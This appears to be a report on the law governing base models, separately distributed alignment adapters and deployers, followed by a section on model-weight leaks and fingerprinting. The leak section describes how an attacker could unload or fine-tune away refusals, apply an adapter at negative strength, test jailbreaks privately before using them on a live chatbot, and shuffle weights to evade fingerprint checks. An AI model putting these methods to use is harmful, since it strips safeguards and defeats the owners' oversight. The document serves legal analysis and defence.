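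A has one copyright claim that doesn't depend on what the adapter contains. To train the adapter, B had to copy the base into a computer's memory. If copyright covers the weights, B needed permission to make that copy and could lose that permission by breaking A's terms. *Rimini* left open the possible defence that the owner of a copy of a program may copy or adapt it as an essential step in using it. Calling the agreement a "licence" doesn't settle who owns the copy. Courts also consider whether the user can transfer the copy and how far the agreement restricts its use. B would have a better chance with this defence if it could use and pass on the base freely than if the base were under a strict private licence.

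### Contracts

The developer of a base model doesn't need a copyright to make a contract. If a user accepts the developer's terms before downloading the base, those terms can explicitly cover adapters, whether or not copyright law treats adapters as derivatives. According to Henderson and Lemley, American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but not terms that merely appear on a website. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require a click, but pages where other people have re-uploaded models often don't.

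A contract binds only the people who accept it, so C promises A nothing by downloading B's adapter. But the adapter is useless without the base, and if A is the only source of the base, C has to accept A's terms to get it. If C can download a copy elsewhere without accepting any terms, A can't bind C this way.

A contract claim can also fail because of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts come under state law and copyright under federal law, so a court may refuse to enforce a contract that recreates a right copyright law withholds. Courts disagree about when to do this. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of an uncopyrightable database, reasoning that a contract affects only the parties to it. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court rejected a lyrics website's claim that Google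 had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions, holding that the terms duplicated copyright's control over copying. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California dismissed claims over the scraping of public posts because X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system".

Licence terms about copying, naming or distributing adapters are the most vulnerable to a preemption challenge. A fee is safer, since courts seldom find a promise to pay preempted. The judge in the X case distinguished terms imposed on millions of users from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. A negotiated licence with B would therefore be harder to challenge than standard terms on a public download page.

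McCabe argues that AI companies already use contracts to get control that copyright does not give them. They sell access to a model as a service, define the customer's output narrowly and reserve every other right. They also claim all improvements and forbid customers to train competing models on the output. A could adopt this approach by hosting the base and letting B train the adapter on it without receiving the base weights. The service agreement would then determine whether B could take a copy of the adapter.

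McCabe wants courts to examine such agreements more closely and suggests three questions for them. Does the contract give one side exclusive control over something that intellectual property law leaves unowned? Could the other side see and value what it was giving up? Would enforcement undermine the limits of copyright? B would have a weak argument on the second question. McCabe is mainly concerned about customers whose data improves a vendor's model in ways they can't observe. B knows it is making an adapter and can put a price on it, so a court would have less reason to release it from a bad deal.

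### Trade secrets

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can cover functional information, so the main objection to copyright in weights doesn't apply. A public base can't qualify, but one that A licenses privately under confidentiality terms can. Even then, the law allows others to discover the secret independently or by reverse engineering.

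B could accidentally reveal part of A's architecture by publishing the adapter, which shows the dimensions of every matrix it modifies and, if it covers every layer, how many layers the base has. If A wants to keep its architecture secret, its agreement with B should forbid publishing the adapter or limit who can receive it.

### Europe and China

Henderson and Lemley cite the legal scholar Begoña Gonzalez Otero, who makes a similar argument about model weights under EU copyright law. The EU also has a separate database right, which the United States lacks. That right rewards investment rather than creativity, but it covers collections of independent items that people can look up individually. A single weight means nothing by itself, so A's base fits the definition poorly.

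The EU's Court of Justice considered a product much like the Game Genie in *Sony v. Datel* (2024). Datel's software altered values that PlayStation games stored in memory while running. The court held that EU software law doesn't protect those values if the add-on doesn't change the program's code or allow anyone to reproduce the program. B can point out that its adapter also leaves A's file unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because Datel's software changed temporary data produced by the game, whereas an adapter changes the effect of the weights themselves.

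In March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a rival that had copied its model for turning photographs into comic-style pictures. MLex's *ByteDance's Douyin wins appeal to safeguard its AI model via competition law* (2025) reports that the rival put the model's architecture and parameters into its own camera app. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) explains that the court relied on unfair competition law, not copyright. China Law and Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. The judgment would help A against a company that copied the base, but B's adapter contains none of the base's parameters.

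According to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, a case in Hangzhou began when the owner of an animated character sued a platform where users had trained image models on pictures of the character. The claim concerned copyright in the character, not in the weights, so the case didn't test a base licence either. No court appears to have decided whether a base licence covers a separately distributed adapter.

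### Whether a guardrail clause would survive

Suppose A's licence ends C's rights if C switches off the alignment adapter. If copyright covers the weights, that term is a serious threat, because C has to copy the base to run it. But American courts treat a breach as infringement only if the broken term is closely tied to one of the copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying. A duty to keep an adapter loaded concerns how C uses its copy, so a court might treat breaking it as only a breach of contract.

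If copyright doesn't cover the weights, C doesn't need A's permission to run them, and the clause can bind C only as a contractual promise. Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use promises are more likely to withstand preemption than bans on competition, because they protect the public rather than A's control over copying. A court would be more suspicious if safety looked like an excuse for a commercial restriction, so a clause that required C to buy A's own adapter would be harder to defend than one that accepted any adapter that passed agreed tests.

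Even if the promise is enforceable, A may recover little in court when it is broken. If C turns off the adapter and the chatbot helps someone commit a crime, the victim suffers the harm, and A may struggle to prove a loss of its own. A could set a reasonable fixed payment for breaches in advance, require C to keep records of which adapter ran, and withhold new versions of the base from a customer that broke the promise.

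The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts ways of getting around technical controls on copyrighted works, is unlikely to help a licensor enforce use of the adapter. The Copyright Office has taken the position that the restriction doesn't cover bypassing a model's guardrails or fine-tuning a model to avoid them. Leaving out a separate adapter file would be even harder to describe as getting around a technical control.

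Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislation, rather than private licences, distinguish between good and bad uses of AI. A law that required safeguards could bind C even if C had never accepted A's terms.

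## Assigning legal responsibility between base, adapter and deployer

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require anyone to keep an alignment adapter loaded. They place duties on the company that provides or develops a model, and that company is hard to identify when the base weights and the adapter have different owners. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on who counts as a model's provider, and under them the adapter's developer almost never will.

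### The one-third rule

The AI Act treats models and the products built on them separately. C's chatbot is an AI system, while A's base is a general-purpose AI model, a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model's provider is the company that develops it or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes someone else's model also becomes a provider.

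Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that changes another provider's model (a downstream modifier) becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier will normally count as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

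The guidelines estimate the compute for a large language model as 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose A trained its base on 15 trillion tokens and B trains its adapter on 100 million.

| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A's base | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold | One third of the base | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| B's adapter | 6 × 8 billion × 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ |

B's training compute is 50,000 times below the threshold. The figure for the adapter is a maximum, because about a third of the operations in ordinary training calculate how to adjust each weight, and LoRA skips that step for the frozen weights. B would have to train on at least 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A set of 4,000 refusals, enough to make an instruct model much safer, contains about 1.2 million tokens.

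If A keeps its compute secret and B can't estimate it, B uses a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold instead. The Commission normally treats a text model trained with more than 10²³ operations as general-purpose. B's adapter is still about 7,000 times too small to reach this lower threshold. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the guidelines don't settle whether a company has to add up successive modifications, but even a thousand adapters of this size would reach only 2% of the original threshold.

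Compute is only an indication, so B could in principle become a provider while using much less. Turning a pretrained-only base into an assistant arguably changes significantly what the model can do competently. However, according to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass the one-third mark. Neither these answers nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Even if B did become a provider, it would have to document only its own changes and training data.

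### The same file from A and from B

The one-third threshold never applies to A. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main pretraining run, and treats everything the original provider does to the model afterwards as development of the same model. An earlier draft would have used the threshold to decide when A's own retraining created a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the final version applies it only to other companies.

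The legal effect of an identical 84-megabyte file therefore depends on who publishes it. The table assumes that A's base has no open-source exemption.

| | A publishes the adapter | B makes it on A's behalf | B publishes it independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | A has to cover the adapter | A has to cover the adapter | Nobody has to cover the adapter |
| Copyright policy | Applies to the adapter's training data | Applies to the adapter's training data | Doesn't apply |
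| Public summary of training content | A may have to update it | A may have to update it | No update |

Whether B is acting on A's behalf depends on the facts of each case. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor. If A keeps the base on its own servers and lets B train the adapter there, A may count as the company making the change.

The rule spares small publishers a lot of paperwork, but it also gives A a reason to leave alignment to others, because A has to document any adapter it ships itself. The rule also affects deadlines. If A placed its base on the EU market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. An adapter that A adds in the meantime is part of the same model, so it appears to get the same extension.

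### When A sells only an unaligned base

A is the provider of the base whether or not the base refuses any requests. A must write technical documentation, give companies like C enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If A is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires safety training, though A should presumably tell C that the base has had none.

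A can avoid some of this work by releasing the base under a free and open-source licence, but delivering the adapter separately complicates that exemption. A loses the exemption by charging for the model, and the Commission treats payment for services the model can't work without as charging for it. A might therefore lose the exemption if it gave away a pretrained-only base and sold the adapter that made it usable. Optional paid extensions don't count, so A would have a better case if the free base were already an assistant. A licence term requiring the adapter would also be risky. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms for particular dangerous uses, but a condition on every use may go too far.

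C's duties concern the chatbot. C sells it under its own name, so C is the provider of the system under the Act, even though C also deploys the model. The Act uses "deployer" to mean an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital that buys the chatbot. For an ordinary chatbot, C mainly has to make sure people know they are talking to a machine.

Much heavier rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, apply from 2 December 2027. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), C's chatbot counts as high-risk if C presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. C also becomes the provider of the model itself if A clearly bars the use of its base in the EU and C builds that base into a chatbot for sale there anyway.

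Under the Act's rules on general-purpose models, A can sell a base with no alignment, B can sell an adapter that barely works, and C can run the base without the adapter, as long as A's documents are in order.

### Above the systemic-risk threshold

The rules are different for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. The provider of such a model has to test it against attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks throughout its lifecycle, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

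A couldn't meet these duties by shipping the base model alone and recommending B's adapter. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk category, although A can count them towards its duty to reduce the risk. These safeguards also have to be effective, and A would find it hard to defend an adapter as its main safeguard when anyone with the files can run the base model without it.

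B would still need to use a third of the original compute to become a provider. It would then have to notify the Commission and take on the full duties for a systemic-risk model. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a stricter proposal in the 2025 draft, which added the original and later compute together. The final text dropped that rule, which left a gap. Suppose A trains a base with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and B adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total passes 10²⁵, but B has used only 22% of A's compute, so B normally isn't a provider, and B's compute doesn't count as A's. Training an adapter uses too little compute to cause this problem on its own, but large-scale reinforcement learning could.

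### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which C could use if A failed to disclose how the base behaves on its own.

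The Commission has since drafted procedural rules for fines. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, with a maximum of ten years. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

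None of these steps settles how the rules apply to adapters. The closest guidance is a set of answers from the AI Office, which CADE summarises in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Under this guidance, obligations may shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. The second factor would suggest that obligations shift toward C, because C decides whether the adapter runs each time the system starts. But B and C can't plan much around that factor without a more precise test.

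### Judging a modification by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that compute alone is a poor measure of what a modification does. They point out that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, and that some changes, such as new standing instructions, need no training at all. Hsu and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 supports them, because training on ordinary instructions undid most of the model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg were responding to the draft guidelines, but the final version keeps the one-third figure.

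Their alternative keeps the one-third compute threshold and adds a scan of consequences, in which the modifier works out how the change could harm each group of people it affects. The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan finds a major risk, the modifier becomes a provider however little compute it used. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the scan, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not.

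It is unclear how this test would classify B's adapter. Hacker and Holweg call a change substantial if it substantially increases a relevant risk, and B's adapter is supposed to reduce risks. But they also treat training on human or AI feedback as generally substantial, because it changes how a model weighs competing values. B might therefore count as a provider if it trained the adapter on preferences, but not if it used supervised refusals, even if the two adapters behaved alike. In either case, B's best defence would be test results showing that the adapter had not increased any important risk.

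Hacker and Holweg count bypassing the weights responsible for refusals as a substantial modification. Unloading the adapter bypasses such weights in the combination that C was running, but it leaves the model as A placed it on the market. Regulators would have to choose which of the two to use as the starting point.

The scan would also burden small publishers, and "major risk" has no numerical definition. But a compute threshold alone is almost useless for regulating adapters, because practically every adapter falls far below it, including one trained specifically to remove refusals.

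### Product liability

A company can comply with the AI Act and still have to pay for harm that its product causes. The Commission's guidelines expressly don't apply to liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and AI. An injured person has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. In some complex cases, courts can presume the defect or the causal link. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data.

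Under the directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. It is liable only for the part it changed. Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial" should mean the same here as under the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. This would make the two laws consistent, but if courts also adopted the Commission's threshold, B would almost never count as a manufacturer, whereas it might quite often under Hacker and Holweg's own test.

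B may also be liable as the manufacturer of a component. The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable along with the manufacturer of the finished product, and software can be a component. C's chatbot is the finished product, and A's base and B's adapter look like two of its components. A court could hold B liable for a defective adapter without considering compute. B could defend itself by showing that the defect came from C's design, for example because C ran the adapter at a quarter of its intended strength. The directive doesn't apply to someone who publishes a free, open-source adapter outside commercial activity.

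The base developer, adapter developer and deployer can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but the contract can't take away the injured person's claim.

Defamation and discrimination fall outside the directive and under national law, where a claimant usually has to prove fault. In a 2013 case about Google's autocomplete feature, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew a search suggestion violated someone's rights. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to hold companies that modify or run language models to a similar standard. If a customer tells C that its chatbot is making false accusations, and C finds that the adapter was inactive, C should fix the problem at once.

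### Testing with and without the adapter

Hacker and Holweg also propose a way to trace the cause of a harmful output. If the original model is still available, testers can run the same prompts through it and the modified version. If only the modified version produces the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier is responsible. If the original does too, its provider is responsible, and both may be liable if the modification made the problem worse. In one of their examples, a chatbot discriminates when it assesses car insurance applications. If the original model doesn't discriminate, the fault must lie in the fine-tuning data.

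A separate adapter makes this comparison easy, because C already has the unmodified base and can switch the adapter on and off. C should be able to find which files and settings to test in its run records. But one answer proves little, because the output varies from run to run, and detecting a small difference takes many prompts. To distinguish reliably between harmful-answer rates of 1% and 2%, testers would need about 2,300 independent prompts for each version.

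The test works best when a modification introduces a new fault, but an alignment adapter more often fails by leaving an old one in place. Suppose the base answers 40% of dangerous requests and the adapter cuts that to 8%. The base alone would also have answered most of the remaining 8%, so the test points to A as the responsible party. But A may have sold the base with a clear warning that it had no safety training, while B promised that its adapter would make the model safe. B's responsibility then depends on that promise and on what customers could reasonably expect from the adapter, neither of which the test covers.

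Harm can also come from the interaction of the two files. A pretrained-only base might contain the knowledge needed to make a poison but ramble when someone asks for instructions. B's adapter makes it answer questions clearly and refuse most dangerous ones. If the combined model doesn't refuse the poison request, it gives usable instructions that neither file could have produced alone. Under the test, B would be responsible, although the knowledge came from A.

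A second adapter makes the cause even harder to identify. Suppose A's base is an instruct model, and C adds two adapters to it, B's and one for reviewing contracts.

| Loaded on A's base | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| B's adapter | 1% |
| Contract-review adapter | 1% |
| Both adapters | 21% |

The 20-point increase appears when testers add the second adapter, whether that is B's or the contract-review adapter. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over both orders and assigns 10 points to each adapter, but this split doesn't measure fault. C has the weakest excuse, because C chose the combination and was in the best position to test it.

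Hacker and Holweg suggest that providers voluntarily deposit their original models in a shared repository. They would like new legislation to let courts presume that an undeposited base was at fault until its provider showed otherwise. Depositing a public base would add little, since copies with a known hash are easy to find. It would matter more for a private base, which A could withdraw or replace before a case reached court.

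### American law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A's base used about 1/140 of that. The total includes a developer's later fine-tuning of an earlier model, so a developer can't stay under the limit by calling its last stage of training an adapter. But a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much compute itself, so B could publish an adapter for even the largest model without taking on any duties under this law.

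SB 53 has an asymmetry like the EU's. A frontier developer must publish a report before it releases a substantially modified version of its model. A would therefore have to publish a report if it substantially changed its own frontier model with an adapter, but nobody would have to publish one if B released the same adapter independently.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and places its duties on the large companies that train frontier models.

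SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have treated adapters very differently. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties, from the model and any "covered model derivative". Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A copy fine-tuned above that level, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become a covered model with its own responsible developer.

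If A had trained a model of that size, it would have stayed responsible for the base with B's adapter, anyone else's small adapter or no adapter. This would have avoided the gap in the later laws, but it would also have made A responsible for changes it might be unable to see or prevent. Developers of open models objected strongly to the bill for this reason.

Ordinary product liability law has no compute threshold, so it may matter more to A and B than these statutes. American courts have decided many cases about machines with missing safety guards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the maker of a moulding machine wasn't liable after a customer cut a hole in its safety gate. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because of evidence that the manufacturer had designed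 it for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder, the court held that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even if the design isn't defective.

An alignment adapter resembles the forklift's guard more than the moulding machine's gate, because the software includes a standard function for switching it off. American courts have not settled whether model weights are a product. But warning customers about running the base without the adapter would cost A and B almost nothing, and would help them if a court decided that weights are a product.

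### Hosts and files made for a harmful purpose

The platform that hosts an adapter has the fewest duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content, and generally protects them from liability until they know about it. But an adapter that removes refusals isn't necessarily illegal, so the host may have no duty to take it down. Hacker and Holweg propose extending similar duties to AI hosts, including providing ways to flag and reduce harm, so that hosts share some responsibility for safe use.

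Some laws instead regulate AI tools by their purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown explains that the ban also covers systems sold without reasonable safety measures against such uses. The ban applies to images, video and audio, so it doesn't affect C's text chatbot. If C sold an image generator whose only protection was an alignment adapter, it might have to show that the adapter was a reasonable safety measure even though customers could unload it.

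This ban covers AI systems, so it may not reach someone who publishes only an adapter file. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, makes it an offence to make, possess or supply anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including information in electronic form. That definition can cover an adapter, however little compute its maker used.

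### Duties and gaps

The table applies these rules to A's 8-billion-parameter base, assuming that all three companies operate commercially in the EU and that A has no open-source exemption.

| Party | Main duties | What the rules don't clearly require |
|---|---|---|
| A, the base licensor | Document the base, inform C about its limitations, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data; possible liability for a defective base | Give the base any safety training, or check B's adapter |
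| B, the adapter publisher | Possible liability for a defective adapter | Test or document the adapter under the AI Act |
| C, the deployer | Tell users that they are talking to a machine; follow the high-risk rules where they apply; liability for a defective chatbot | Keep the adapter loaded |
| The host | Accept reports of illegal content and act on them | Check whether an adapter removes refusals |

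## When the base weights leak

The laws and contracts that bind A, B and C are hard to enforce against an anonymous person who obtains the files without permission. That person has promised A nothing, keeps no run records, and can load or leave out any adapter. What they can do depends on which files they have.

### What each leak gives away

The table assumes that A and B both kept their files private until the leak.

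| What leaks | What the holder can do | What protection remains | What the owners still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base alone | Run it, fine-tune it and publish it | Whatever A trained into the base or filtered out of its data | New versions of the base, and the adapter |
| The adapter alone | Read its settings and matrix sizes, but run nothing | The secrecy of the base | The base, and new adapters |
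| Both files | Run C's product, or the base alone | B's refusals, until the holder unloads the adapter | New versions of both |
| A merged model | Run C's product | B's refusals, until the holder trains them away | New versions, and the separate files |

These cases change if one of the files was already public. If anyone can download B's adapter, leaking the base in effect leaks both. Someone who steals a pretrained-only base then also has B's assistant training, and can fine-tune away the refusals while keeping the ability to hold a conversation. This saves them only a modest amount of work, since plenty of other assistant training data is public.

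If the base is public, an attacker with a leaked adapter has everything needed to run C's product. They can test thousands of jailbreaks on a private computer, where C's gateway won't record them, and use the successful ones on C's live chatbot. They can also try loading the adapter at negative strength, which pushes the model away from what B taught it. On an instruct model, that might also weaken the refusals A trained into it. B should therefore guard an adapter for a public base carefully, even though the file is only 84 megabytes.

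A stolen merged model carries B's refusals, so a casual user will run into them, but a determined user can remove them by fine-tuning or, with a copy of the base, by subtraction. Because anyone with the merged model could also subtract a public adapter to recover A's secret base, C's merged file needs the same security as the base.

### LLaMA, 2023

The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a base model with no assistant training. Meta announced it in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Soon after applications opened, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a user of the message board 4chan posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down.

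Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the LLaMA leak as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak, and told Vice that its release strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness". It also began asking websites to remove copies. In a notice dated 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to take down the llama-dl repository for hosting the model or helping people download it. The contractor alleged that most copies of the repository infringed too, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. That made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but didn't affect the BitTorrent copies.

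Vicuna, Guanaco and the other split releases of 2023 all needed LLaMA's weights, and anyone without Meta's approval could now use a leaked copy. In June, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the consequences of the leak. Their letter, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), mentioned that people had used LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. It also mentioned Alpaca, a Stanford chatbot based on LLaMA, which went offline shortly after its release because it gave false and troubling answers.

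The senators questioned whether "leak" was the right word, since Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had tracked misuse or sent takedown notices. They also noted that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, complied when asked to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money.

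That comparison is not a fair test of Meta's safety training, because one model is a pretrained-only base and the other is a finished assistant. But after a leak, A should expect the public and politicians to judge the base in the same way, by what it does on its own, however safe it was in C's product.

### Mistral, 2024

The next major leak came from a customer. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that in most early user tests, the model matched or beat Mixtral, the best open model from the French company Mistral.

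Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning that Mistral had stored its weights with fewer bits to save memory.

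Rounding the weights didn't contain the damage, because another user soon posted a version in an ordinary format, which can't restore the lost precision but is easier to fine-tune. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but didn't publicly demand a takedown. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and it had better ones coming. A would have much more to lose if the leaked file were its main product.

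This leak started with a customer's employee, so Mistral's own security may have been excellent. If A licenses its base to 20 companies and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 33% in the first year and 70% over three years.

### Incidents since 2025

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a major model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Several incidents that people called leaks involved something else.

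TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes screenshots that circulated in August 2025, showing since-deleted repositories with "gpt-oss" in their names. At worst, the leak exposed a planned release early, because OpenAI was about to give those weights away. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported the official release on 5 August.

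In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, some of which described an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. In April, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of someone who worked for an outside contractor, and Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location from what an earlier breach had revealed about Anthropic's practices. They could send the model prompts, but neither account describes anyone copying its weights. Anthropic could cut off that kind of access, but it couldn't stop someone from using a stolen copy of the weights.

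In the third incident, in October, researchers from the security company Cathedral used an AI agent to enter Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached sales, human resources and IT data, including pay details and internal messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not accessed source code, customer conversations or model weights, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

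In July 2026, Hugging Face also suffered a break-in. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders had reached internal datasets and credentials, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models. A tampered download would pose a different danger to C than a leak, and C would catch it by checking the base's hash at start-up.

People can also take the knowledge behind a model, or imitate the model from outside. In 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, the engineer had uploaded more than two thousand pages of documents to a personal account. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation requires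 only a model's answers, so it can be done while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none happened. A developer might not notice a theft if nobody publishes the stolen copy, and the law often doesn't require developers to disclose the thefts they do notice.

### Recognising a leaked base

Quantising or fine-tuning the weights changes their hash. To link an altered model to the base, A needs a fingerprint, a feature that survives those changes.

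B's adapter leaves the token embeddings unchanged, so comparing them with A's is a very simple way to check whether a leaked model was built on A's weights. If someone leaks C's merged model in its original format, its 525 million embedding values will be identical to A's. If someone has quantised or fine-tuned the file, the values will still be very close to A's, whereas those of a separately trained model would be quite different.

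A careful thief can defeat an entry-by-entry comparison. The feed-forward block in each layer of A's model has 14,336 internal units, and their order is arbitrary. If the thief shuffles them and rearranges all three feed-forward matrices to match, the model gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with A's. A more robust method runs text through both models and uses the activations to pair up the units before comparing the weights.

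Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of comparison in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their statistical tests identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairings of 21 open models, including models with long fine-tuning. They developed a separate test, based on matching activations, for cases where someone has disguised the weights or changed the architecture. This test also identified the parts that Meta had reused from Llama 3.1 8B in a smaller model. These results are strong evidence that the tests would work on an 8-billion-parameter base like A's, but 21 models are a small sample of the millions online, and A needs the suspect's weights to run the tests.

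If the thief only sells access to a chatbot, A has to identify the model from its answers. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 models to give a particular reply to a secret prompt. The owner can then identify a copy by sending it that prompt. The fingerprint survived later fine-tuning in their tests, and the models otherwise behaved normally. But a thief who discovers the prompt can block it or train the reply away. A also has to train the reply into the base weights, because a fingerprint in B's adapter disappears when someone unloads the adapter.

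Both methods can show that a model descends from A's base, but not that anyone stole it, because a licensed customer's model would match too. To find out whose copy leaked, A can give each customer a slightly different file. For example, it could pick 10,000 weights at secret positions and nudge each one up or down in a pattern unique to C. If a suspect file came from another customer, about 5,000 of the nudges would match C's pattern by chance, give or take 50. If fine-tuning or rounding had scrambled most of the pattern but 5,500 nudges still matched, chance would be an implausible explanation.

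Two customers who compare their copies can find the altered positions and disrupt them. Blending the weights of several models may also destroy a watermark. *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, Ran and colleagues, 2024) found that a watermark added through quantisation didn't survive blending, whereas an instructional fingerprint did. Each copy also has a different hash, so A would have to give B a list of valid hashes. Otherwise C's start-up check would reject C's legitimate base.

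### Who answers for the harm

If a criminal uses A's leaked base to run a fraud, the criminal is responsible, but the victims may try to sue someone easier to find.

A's position depends partly on how well it protected the file. A could judge this using a framework that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises it as 38 ways of attacking weights and five security levels, matched to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The framework doesn't prescribe a level, so A has to decide which attackers it needs to stop.

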